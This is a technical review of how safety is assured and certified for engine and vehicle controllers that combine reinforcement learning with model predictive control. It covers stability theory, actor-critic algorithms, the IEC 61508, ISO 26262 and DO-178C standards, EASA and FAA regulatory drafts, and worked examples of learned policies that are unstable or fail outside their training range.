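# Safety assurance of controllers that combine reinforcement learning with model predictive control in engines and transport

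## Background: feedback control, reinforcement learning and model predictive control

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares it with what the machine should be doing, and adjusts the machine's inputs to reduce the difference. Cruise control in a car, for example, measures the speed and sets the throttle and brakes. Reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC) are two ways of building such a controller. RL uses trial and error, usually in simulation, to find a rule for choosing inputs. MPC uses a mathematical model of the machine to plan a short sequence of inputs, and replans many times a second. A hybrid controller contains both. Designers usually hope that the RL part will tune itself to a machine that nobody has modelled well, while the MPC part keeps the machine within its limits.

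Safety assurance uses proofs, test results and a written argument connecting them to justify confidence that a controller is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is an authority's formal approval. An authority may withhold approval from a well-argued design because no accepted rule covers it, and a manufacturer needs assurance even where approval is not legally required.

### The plant and the closed loop

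Control engineers call the machine the plant. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe it by an equation for its motion and a list of limits:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad g(x_k, u_k) \le 0.$$

Here $k$ counts control steps, $x_k$ is the state (the quantities that determine what happens next), $u_k$ is the input that the controller sets, and $w_k$ is an uncontrolled disturbance. The function $g$ collects the constraints.

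Take a car that should hold 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, on a road with a limit of 30 m/s. Let $x_k$ be its speed minus the target, $u_k$ the commanded acceleration and $w_k$ the pull of hills and wind. With a control step of 0.1 s,

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 0.1\,(u_k + w_k), \qquad x_k \le 2, \qquad -3 \le u_k \le 2.$$

The policy, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$, is the rule that turns measurements into inputs. In RL it is usually a neural network, but for this car a simple formula is enough, $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$, so the further the car is above its target speed, the harder it brakes. The plant and the policy acting on each other form the closed loop, which here is $x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + 0.1\,w_k$.

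**Stability** is about settling. A target state $\bar x$ is asymptotically stable if every start near it satisfies

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k),$$

where $\beta$ grows with the initial error and shrinks to zero as $k$ increases. In words, a small error stays small and eventually dies out. On a flat, windless road the car's error shrinks by 5% a step and is below a tenth of its initial size after 4.5 seconds.

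For complicated plants nobody can check every trajectory, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function: an energy-like function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step,

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -\alpha(\|x_k - \bar x\|),$$

with $\alpha$ positive away from the target. If the "energy" must keep falling, the state has to end up at the bottom. For the car, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since it drops by 9.75% each step. The attraction of the method is that it replaces a question about the whole future with a question about one step, though that step has to pass the check at every state in the region.

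Disturbances can keep the car from settling at its target speed. A 5% uphill grade pulls the car back at roughly 0.5 m/s², and under the one-line policy the speed settles 1 m/s below target. Schoellig and colleagues use input-to-state stability for this case, meaning that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the largest disturbance.

**Safety**, in the sense that matters here, means staying within the limits. Meeting them now is not enough. A car doing 30 m/s fifty metres before a 20 m/s zone breaks no limit, but at 3 m/s² it needs 83 metres to slow down, so a violation is already unavoidable. What safety needs is an invariant set, a set $S$ of states that the closed loop never leaves:

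$$x_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \in S \ \text{ for all } k \ge 0.$$

If $S$ lies inside the constraints, a plant that starts in $S$ will always be safe. Suppose hills and wind together change the car's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Then the errors between −2 and 2 m/s form an invariant set for the car, because the next error can be no larger in magnitude than $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 = 1.95$ m/s.

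The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about hills. On a 15% descent, the same car settles at about 3 m/s above its target speed, which is over the speed limit, so it is stable but unsafe. A car can also be safe without ever settling, for example if its speed keeps varying between 26 and 29 m/s.

### Reinforcement learning

An RL agent learns its policy from a reward, a number that scores each step. For the car it could be minus the speed error, with a further deduction for harsh acceleration. The agent searches for the policy with the largest expected return,

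$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 s, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for about a quarter of one percent. A speed limit enters this sum only as a penalty, to be weighed against everything else in the reward.

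Most RL methods for continuous inputs such as throttle position are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy network, $\mu_\varphi(x)$. The critic is a second network, $Q_\theta(x,u)$, which estimates the return from applying input $u$ in state $x$ and following the policy afterwards. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the version from which many later ones descend, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It repeats five operations:

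1. Apply the actor's output plus random noise, $u = \mu_\varphi(x) + \mathcal{N}$. The noise is the exploration: without it the agent would never see what other inputs do.
2. Store the state, input, reward and next state $(x, u, r, x')$ in a replay buffer, and draw a random batch of past entries from it.
3. For each entry compute a target value, $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(x', \mu_{\varphi'}(x'))$, and adjust the critic to reduce $(Q_\theta(x,u) - y)^2$.
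4. Adjust the actor along $\nabla_u Q_\theta(x,u)\, \nabla_\varphi \mu_\varphi(x)$, the direction in which the critic's estimate rises.
5. Move slow copies of both networks, $\theta'$ and $\varphi'$, a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones.

Random draws from the buffer break up the strong correlation between successive measurements. The slow copies are used because the critic's target depends on the critic itself, and a network trained towards its own output tends to diverge. Even with both measures, Lillicrap and colleagues point out that convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks. In a car-racing game, some of their training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others with the same settings failed to produce a sensible one.

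Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) later showed, in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, that the critic in such schemes tends to overestimate values, and they proposed a refinement to address this. If two inputs both have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, the larger estimate averages 0.5. An actor trained to increase the critic's estimate similarly favours inputs whose values are overestimated, and the target in step 3 passes these errors on to earlier states. In the worst case, very bad states acquire high values, which is undesirable in a controller for a physical machine.

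Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(x', \mu_{\varphi'}(x') + \varepsilon\big).$$

The small clipped noise $\varepsilon$ stops the actor from exploiting narrow spikes in the critic's estimate, and the actor updates only once for every two critic updates. Removing the twin-critic minimum cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot but made no real difference on a simulated running robot. The damage from overestimation therefore varies a good deal with the plant, and TD3 does not bound how the plant behaves. Plain DDPG also remains in use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes it among the methods for an underwater vehicle that tracks pipelines.

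Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, trained DDPG to follow another car at a one-second gap, a problem with only three state variables. Training took a million steps, or 28 hours of simulated driving, and ran in 37 minutes on a desktop computer. They trained three times and kept the best policy, because each run converged to a slightly different one.

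### Model predictive control

At every step $k$, MPC measures the state $x_k$ and solves an optimisation problem over the next $N$ steps. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which in the present notation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}} \quad & \bar V(x_{N|k}) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \\
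\text{subject to} \quad & x_{0|k} = x_k, \\
& x_{i+1|k} = \hat f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}), \\
& g(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}) \le 0, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1, \\
& x_{N|k} \in S_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_{i|k}$ is the state that the model $\hat f$ predicts at time $k$ for $i$ steps later. The stage cost $\ell$ corresponds to a negative reward in reinforcement learning. The terminal cost $\bar V$ estimates the cost incurred after the plan ends, and the terminal set $S_f$ keeps the plan from ending in a state from which the constraints can no longer be met.

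The solution is a sequence of inputs, but the controller applies only the first before measuring and solving again. This repeated planning provides feedback, which a precomputed schedule lacks. It is needed because the standard model does not include disturbances. Suppose the car is exactly at its target speed and the model assumes a flat road. The best plan is then to do nothing for the full horizon, say five seconds. If the road actually climbs at 5%, the car would lose 2.5 m/s if the controller carried out the whole plan before measuring again. If the controller applies only the first input, the car loses 0.05 m/s, and the next plan starts from the car's actual speed.

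A small change in the horizon can greatly affect how well MPC performs. In the car-following problem of Lin and colleagues, MPC with a 2.7-second horizon had a cost 1,370% above the optimum for the whole episode. With a 2.8-second horizon, the excess was 2.2%. They suspect the change was so sharp because their cost function is close to an absolute value, and a quadratic cost gave a gentler transition. A good terminal cost allows a shorter horizon, which reduces computation.

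In some cases, no plan may meet all the constraints, so the solver has nothing to return. Designers therefore want recursive feasibility (if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step). Many use constraint tightening, planning with stricter limits than the real ones to leave room for model error. Designers also commonly replace hard limits with steep penalties for exceeding them, so that the solver returns the least bad plan.

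### How the two compare

Reiter and colleagues compare MPC and RL in a table that they call "simplified and conceptual", and they warn that exceptions may exist. The rows below cover the properties most relevant to safety. The entries on data and the exceptions come from their discussion.

| Property | MPC | RL | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability theory | Strong | Minor | The usual stability notions need a suitable cost function, so they do not fit every control problem |
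| Constraints | Part of the problem statement | Hard to achieve | RL has constrained variants, but they tend to be overcautious or to break limits anyway |
| Data | Little, to identify the model | Very many samples | Most "model-free" RL still trains on a simulation model |
| Computing time in operation | High | Low | Solvers for linear MPC are fast and reliable; small problems allow a precomputed solution |
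| Computing time beforehand | Low | High | RL may also need manual tuning of its settings |
| Outside the training range | Inherent generalisation | Poor | MPC generalises only where its model is still accurate; training on many varied models helps RL |

The gap on stability has not closed since. Schoellig and colleagues (2026) list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic". In the tutorial slides *Markov Decision Processes*, Hoffmann (2026) still lists safety, generalisation and guarantees as typical difficulties of RL, and online computing and the need for a model as those of MPC.

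Worst-case running time is easier to certify for a neural network than for a nonlinear MPC solver, though the table's row on computing time does not show this difference. The network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so its running time is easy to bound. The solver often has no such bound, and outside special classes such as convex quadratic programs it may fail to return even a feasible plan.

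The entries in MPC's favour all depend on the model. MPC guarantees that the model will satisfy the constraints, but this guarantee extends to the plant only as far as the mismatch between model and plant allows. Reiter and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to check a physical model over the plant's whole range of states. MPC often works well even with modest model errors, and robust versions explicitly account for bounded ones.

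Most of the reviewed studies found that MPC outperformed RL when the model was known, by less than 4% in two cases and by 16% in another. Some authors reported that RL performed better where models were poor, but they had not tried robust control as the alternative.

The car-following study shows both patterns. With an exact model and starting conditions within the training range, the RL policy's cost was 5.8% above the optimum. When another car cut in closer than any had in training, the excess rose to 17.2%, while MPC stayed at the optimum. Lin and colleagues then replaced the simple model with a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius, including a 0.2-second control delay and a power limit that neither controller had been designed for. On three standard driving cycles in this simulation, MPC's cost was 7.5% to 52.2% higher than RL's.

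That is a real advantage for RL, although the MPC was basic, and a designer who knew of the delay could have included it in the model. The cost also combines gap-keeping with comfort and control effort. MPC did worse on jerk but kept the gap more accurately on all three cycles. On the most aggressive cycle, the gap fell as much as 2.2 metres below the desired gap under RL, compared with 1.2 metres under MPC. Lin and colleagues gave neither controller a hard limit on the gap because they knew of no way to guarantee one with RL.

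## Setting the safety requirement: what standards and regulators ask for

A limit, such as a maximum cylinder pressure or a minimum gap to the car ahead, becomes a safety requirement once engineers have worked out what happens when the controller breaks it and how often that would be tolerable. Most sectors have a standard procedure for this. Engineers grade each function by the harm its failure could cause, and the grade, called the integrity level, determines how rigorous the evidence must be.

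### From a hazard to a requirement

In this example, a hybrid controller sets the timing and quantity of the fuel injected into each cylinder of a stationary engine that drives a generator. The figures below are invented, but the steps are typical of work under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions.

The hazard analysis starts with the ways the controller could hurt someone. If it injects too much fuel, or injects it too early, cylinder pressure can exceed what the engine can withstand. The cylinder head may then crack and throw hot gas or metal into the room. The worst credible outcome is an operator's death, which determines the severity of the hazard. Suppose the company that runs the engine accepts at most one such death per 100,000 years of operation.

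Most pressure excesses would kill nobody. Say that one in ten breaks the engine open, and that an operator stands nearby for a tenth of the running time. The controller may then cause an excess at most

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 10^{-3}\ \text{times a year},$$

or, at 8,000 running hours a year, $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ times an hour. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and a rate between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ an hour corresponds to SIL 2.

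The result depends on assumptions unrelated to the controller. If the operator spent every shift beside the engine, the permitted rate would fall to $1.25 \times 10^{-8}$ an hour, which is in the SIL 3 range. Keeping people out of the engine room may well be cheaper than producing the extra software evidence that SIL 3 requires.

The engineers then write a requirement for the closed loop. For example, peak pressure must stay below 200 bar in every combustion cycle, and after any measured peak above 190 bar, the controller must cut the fuel to that cylinder before the next injection. The MPC can take the 200 bar limit directly as a constraint. A penalty for high pressure in an RL agent's reward does not meet the requirement.

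The hourly rate is mainly useful for random hardware faults, such as a failed pressure sensor, for which manufacturers have statistics. Software does not wear out, and a programming error gives the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 and related standards therefore set procedures for software instead, with stricter specification, review and testing at higher levels. A trained policy is like software in this respect because its mistakes are already in its weights when it enters service. Engineers could try to measure how often those mistakes cause failures, but a target of one failure in eight million hours would require even more hours of testing.

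| Sector and main standard | Levels, lowest to highest | Numerical target at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| General industry: IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures an hour, in continuous operation |
| Road: ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D | Below $10^{-8}$ an hour, for random hardware faults |
| Rail: EN 50126 family | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ an hour |
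| Aviation: ARP4754 for systems, DO-178C for software | Development assurance level (DAL) E to A | Below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, for a catastrophic failure |

Car makers instead follow ISO 26262, under which engineers set the level by rating how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver could control the outcome. Complete loss of braking at motorway speed receives ASIL D because it can kill, can happen on almost any journey, and leaves the driver little way to prevent harm. A cruise controller that fails to accelerate may need no ASIL. Using a neural network does not change the level in either case, but it makes the evidence much harder to produce.

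### Why tracing code to requirements fails for a trained network

Manufacturers normally use the standard DO-178C to show aviation authorities that airborne software is acceptable. The developer breaks each system requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them, and records the links in both directions. An auditor can then trace a requirement, such as a pressure limit, to the lines of code that enforce it, or trace any line back to the requirement behind it. A line that traces to no requirement is suspect because it might do something nobody intended. The developer must also show that tests based on the requirements exercise the code. The tests must execute every statement at level C, and must also exercise the decisions in the code at levels B and A, most thoroughly at A.

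A small policy network with ten measurements as inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,929 trained parameters. The code that evaluates it is a few short loops, and every line has an obvious purpose, such as multiplying inputs by weights. But the network's behaviour comes from the parameters, and nobody can identify which ones keep the pressure below 200 bar.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE issued a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning. Their slides for the US regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise how machine learning differs from conventional software development. Conventional software is designed by people for other people to read and audit, and its source code traces to functional requirements.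 With machine learning, the design comes from data. People cannot directly understand it, and its details do not trace directly to its intended function.

Test coverage also stops being a useful measure for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron contributes to every calculation, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. One run of the 4,929-number network executes every line of its code but shows almost nothing about how it will respond to the next input.

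The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. The developer has to justify the process that produced the network, as well as the finished code. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe the main objectives in EASA's guidance:

- The training, validation and test data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and the developer has checked their quality.
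- The model meets its performance targets on independent data.
- The developer gives a quantified generalisation bound, that is, a limit on how much performance may drop on new inputs.
- Moving the trained model from a workstation to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it.
- Records show how each version of the model came about, from raw data to final weights.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that testing on a finite data set cannot meet these objectives by itself, because there are far too many possible inputs. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which proves a property for a whole range of inputs at once. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of test cases, but it covers only the network's outputs.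 The pressure limit is a property of the closed loop, so proving that it holds would also require a model of the engine and a bound on that model's error.

RL makes learning assurance harder. In supervised learning, an auditor can inspect the inputs and correct answers before training begins. An RL agent produces its own data by exploration, usually in a simulator, and engineers express what they want from it only through the reward. An auditor would have to examine the reward, the simulator and the range of situations the agent met, which existing objectives on data quality do not cover well. AMLAS-RL, the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), is one attempt to structure a safety argument for RL components.

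Some people in aviation doubt that this kind of evidence can replace an understanding of the system. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the trade publisher Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. EASA is less strict and expects additional safety measures to offset the remaining risk when a model cannot be fully understood.

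In a hybrid controller, the MPC part fits the older rules much better than the RL part does. People write the solver, and the 200 bar limit in its constraints traces directly to the requirement. The MPC part's weak point is the engine model, since traceable code can still plan with wrong predictions.

### Aviation: several drafts, and little yet for reinforcement learning

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 they were working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

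Publication of the draft standard will not help most builders of RL controllers, because it covers only models trained offline by supervised learning, and only up to DAL C, the level for "major" failures. Developers must still carry out a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C. SAE International and EUROCAE have deferred RL to a second issue. EUROCAE plans a report, targeted for 30 June 2027, on what RL would require beyond the present draft.

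EASA is working on formal rules and guidance in parallel. It published the first proposed rules, in notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are meant to apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation, according to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* mentions RL only among later extensions. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to individual branches of aviation. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026.

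EASA's guidance takes the form of concept papers. EASA describes Issue 02, from 2024, as neither definitive nor detailed, but may refer to it in individual certification projects. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 was still a proposal in September, when EASA presented its approach to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

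EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. A learned fuel controller that acts many times a second is clearly above Level 1. Whether it belongs to Level 2 or to Level 3, which NPA 2025-07 does not cover, presumably depends on what the crew can notice and override.

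mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes several ideas that matter for hybrid controllers. Assurance extends to training scenarios as well as data, which suits RL. A precise description of the operating conditions stands in for the missing link between behaviour and requirements: the developer shows that the system behaves acceptably inside the declared conditions, and that it stays inside them. For Level 3, an independent system may take over the role of the watchful human. EASA would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where failure would be catastrophic. These are proposals, and the final text may differ.

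For **aircraft engines**, the European rule CS-E 50 and its American counterpart, 14 CFR 33.28, require that no single failure in the control system leads to a hazardous engine effect, and that loss of thrust control is rare enough for the intended aircraft. They also require the manufacturer to develop the software by a method that the authority has approved and that matches how critical the function is. For airliner engines this usually means DO-178C at level A. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, which would exclude them from level A engine software.

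A hybrid controller might let manufacturers use a learned policy in a system whose failure could be catastrophic. ARP4754 allows designers to give independent parts of a system different assurance levels. If a catastrophe requires both parts to fail, one can be at level A and the other at level C. A manufacturer could therefore try to develop the MPC safety layer to level A and the learned policy to level C, the highest level the draft ED-324 covers. ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, describes a similar division between a trusted monitor and a complex function.

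This would be difficult in practice. A safety layer that shares its sensors with the policy is hardly independent of it, and a nonlinear solver with no firm bound on its running time is a poor candidate for level A. EASA does not accept a lower level just because the learned component is part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would have to show that the layer contains every harmful action the policy could take.

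The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function at DAL D, where a failure has only minor effects. It submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way of showing compliance for that use. The case is a useful precedent for documentation, but it provides much less support for a controller that acts directly on an engine, with no pilot to reject a bad output. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

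### Road, rail and machinery

Road vehicles have two main safety standards, which divide hazards by their cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. The car-following policy of Lin and colleagues showed this sort of weakness when its performance worsened after another car cut in closer than any had in training, even though nothing in the car had broken. A hybrid controller needs both standards, because its MPC model can be wrong on a wet road even if all the hardware and code are sound.

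ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements them for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. National authorities approve cars for sale under vehicle regulations. Manufacturers use the three standards to support their case for approval, but meeting the standards does not by itself grant it.

Railways use the EN 50126 family of standards. EN 50126 sets out the process, from hazard analysis to a tolerable rate for each hazard and then a SIL. EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software. A train's speed controller therefore raises much the same difficulty as an aircraft's. The numerical target is easy to pass down to the hardware, but the software standard is written for requirements that people can trace into a design.

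IEC 61508 remains the starting point for stationary engines and industrial machines. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a companion document on functional safety and AI, was still a draft in June 2026, when ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it as forthcoming.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, deals with learning more directly. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. An independent body will have to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they conform. The regulation would cover the generator set in the example above. It does not cover aircraft, trains, ships or ordinary road vehicles as means of transport, although it can apply to machinery mounted on some of them.

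### Whether a controller may keep learning in service

Aviation regulators currently do not accept controllers that keep learning in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposal does not permit continuous or online learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must train offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. The draft ED-324 has the same restriction. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, and will consider only fixed ones at first. The engine rules CS-E 50 and 14 CFR 33.28 do not explicitly ban learning in operation, but a manufacturer would need an approved method for verifying software that changes after approval, and DO-178C has no obvious one.

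This is because an authority approves the small network's 4,929 specific numbers based on tests and analysis of them. After one learning step, the aircraft carries a different set, and the evidence may no longer apply. The new policy is probably better on average, but it may respond much worse to some rare condition.

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the EN 50126 family contain no general prohibition of this kind, but they call for the developer to analyse the impact of a change and repeat the affected verification, which is impractical for a policy that changes every few minutes. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, car makers must also assess whether a software update affects the vehicle's approval. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives an assessor little encouragement to accept a learning controller, because it lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. However,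 software that corrects faults is not quite the same as a learning controller, and a developer may depart from the recommendation with a good justification.

The Machinery Regulation is the clearest exception, because it allows self-evolving behaviour under certain conditions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve and set limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For the generator engine, this suggests a controller that keeps learning to save fuel while the 200 bar limit and the software that enforces it stay fixed.

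Many petrol cars already have controllers that adapt within fixed limits, learning a correction to the fuel quantity as injectors and sensors age. Engineers can accept this because the correction is one number with a known range, and they can test the engine across that range. The same argument might work for an RL agent that adjusts two or three MPC settings, but it cannot work for one with thousands of freely changing weights unless the safety layer remains effective whatever the policy does.

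## Checking whether reinforcement learning alone can be shown to be stable

The safety layer would be unnecessary if engineers could prove that a trained policy keeps the plant stable and within its limits. A high score in training does not guarantee either, because even a policy that maximizes discounted reward may let the plant drift away from its intended operating point.

### An optimal policy can be unstable

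Suppose that a plant's error grows by 10% a step unless the controller corrects it. Some large tankers behave roughly like this: once they start to turn, they turn faster until somebody steers against it. With $x$ as the error and $u$ as the correction,

$$x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -K x_k .$$

The designer sets a penalty of $0.01\,x_k^2 + u_k^2$ per step, which weights squared steering 100 times as heavily as squared error. An RL agent whose reward is minus this penalty searches for the gain $K$ with the lowest discounted total penalty.

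This problem has an exact solution. From a starting error $x_0$ the lowest total is $P x_0^2$, and the standard equations, as given by de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, reduce to

$$P = 0.01 + \frac{1.21\,\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}, \qquad K = \frac{1.1\,\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.8, $P$ is about 0.098 and $K$ about 0.080. The error then grows by 2% each step and doubles every 35 steps. The total cost stays finite because each step counts for 20% less than the one before, while the squared error grows by only 4%.

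| Policy | $K$ | Error multiplied each step by | Error after 100 steps, starting from 1 | Total cost at discount 0.8 | Total cost without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 1.100 | 13,781 | 0.313 | Infinite |
| Optimal at discount 0.8 | 0.080 | 1.020 | 7.4 | 0.098 | Infinite |
| Optimal without discounting | 0.226 | 0.874 | 0.0000014 | 0.157 | 0.259 |

An agent that solved this problem perfectly would choose the unstable policy, because the stable policy's total penalty is about 60% higher at a discount factor of 0.8. More training or a larger network would only bring the agent closer to the unstable policy.

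Raising the discount factor easily fixes this example. The optimal policy is stable for every value above 5/6, and at 0.99, a common choice in RL, the error shrinks by 12% a step. But the threshold depends on the plant and the cost, and some problems have more than one. De Brusse and colleagues give an example with two state variables in which the optimal policy is stable for discount factors below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. They also show that an optimal policy can be unstable because optimality guarantees stability only for an imaginary plant whose state shrinks by an extra factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each step. In the tanker example, that factor turns 1.02 into 0.91.

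*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gave sufficient conditions for stability for nonlinear plants. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) treated the discount factor as an adjustable parameter. If the inputs can steer the plant to its target and any departure from the target shows up in the cost, optimal control with a discount factor close enough to 1 brings the state near the target from any bounded set of starting states.

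How close to 1 is close enough? Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, derive a condition that, for a perfect model and an infinite horizon, becomes

$$B\,(1-\gamma) < 1,$$

where $B$ bounds the optimal undiscounted cost as a multiple of the current state's cost. For the tanker, $B$ is 0.259/0.01, or about 25.9, so the condition asks for a discount factor above 0.961. The true threshold is 0.833, so the condition is safe but rather cautious.

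Model error reduces the margin. In their pendulum example, Moldenhauer and colleagues can guarantee stability despite a relative mismatch of 0.0000015, which comes only from integrating the same equations with two numerical methods. An engine model will have a far larger error. In the pendulum example, the guarantee allows slightly more mismatch with a discount factor of 0.95 than with no discounting, so discounting is not always harmful.

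This theory covers only optimal or nearly optimal policies, and an RL agent may not find one. Its critic learns by trying to satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that, for linear plants in continuous time, at most one solution of this equation gives a stable closed loop. The undiscounted tanker problem also has a false solution, with a cost of $-0.039\,x^2$ and a policy that multiplies the error by 1.144 each step. A designer would reject a negative cost at once, but would find the corresponding mistake in a large network much harder to notice. So even with a suitable discount factor, someone has to check the policy that training produced.

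### Constrained reinforcement learning bounds an average

RL researchers often handle limits by giving the agent a second cost, $c_k$, which measures the violation at step $k$, and a budget $d$ for the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \cdots\,] \le d .$$

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward among the policies that keep the expected constraint violation within a set limit, so the designer no longer has to guess how heavily to penalise each violation.

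Because the constraint limits only the expected value, it can permit rare but large violations. For the generator engine with its limit of 200 bar, let $c_k$ be the number of bar by which the peak in cycle $k$ exceeds the limit, and suppose the constraint allows an average excess of 0.1 bar per run. A policy that stays below 200 bar in 999 runs and reaches 300 bar once in the thousandth has an average excess of exactly 0.1 bar, so it satisfies the constraint even though the 300 bar peak may crack the cylinder head.

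A smaller budget makes such runs rarer, but the agent must then estimate the expectation from runs that almost never include a serious excess. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, consider these methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses for this reason. I think these methods are still worth using inside a hybrid controller, because the safety layer has less to correct when the policy rarely approaches a limit.

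### Outside the training range

Policies can also fail in conditions that training never covered, and a small example shows why training results cannot predict how a policy will behave in those conditions.

Suppose an agent learns to control the car from the background section, and the speed error stays between −2 and 2 m/s throughout training. The resulting network happens to compute

$$u = -0.5\,x + \max(0,\, x-2).$$

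Within the training range, this policy is identical to the earlier one, $u=-0.5\,x$. The second term comes from a hidden unit that outputs zero at every training state, so training never changes its weight, which may be left over from the random initial values. At 3 m/s above the target speed, the car brakes at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s², and at 5 m/s above, it accelerates. On the 15% descent where the car settled at 3 m/s above the target speed under the earlier policy, it would now keep gaining speed.

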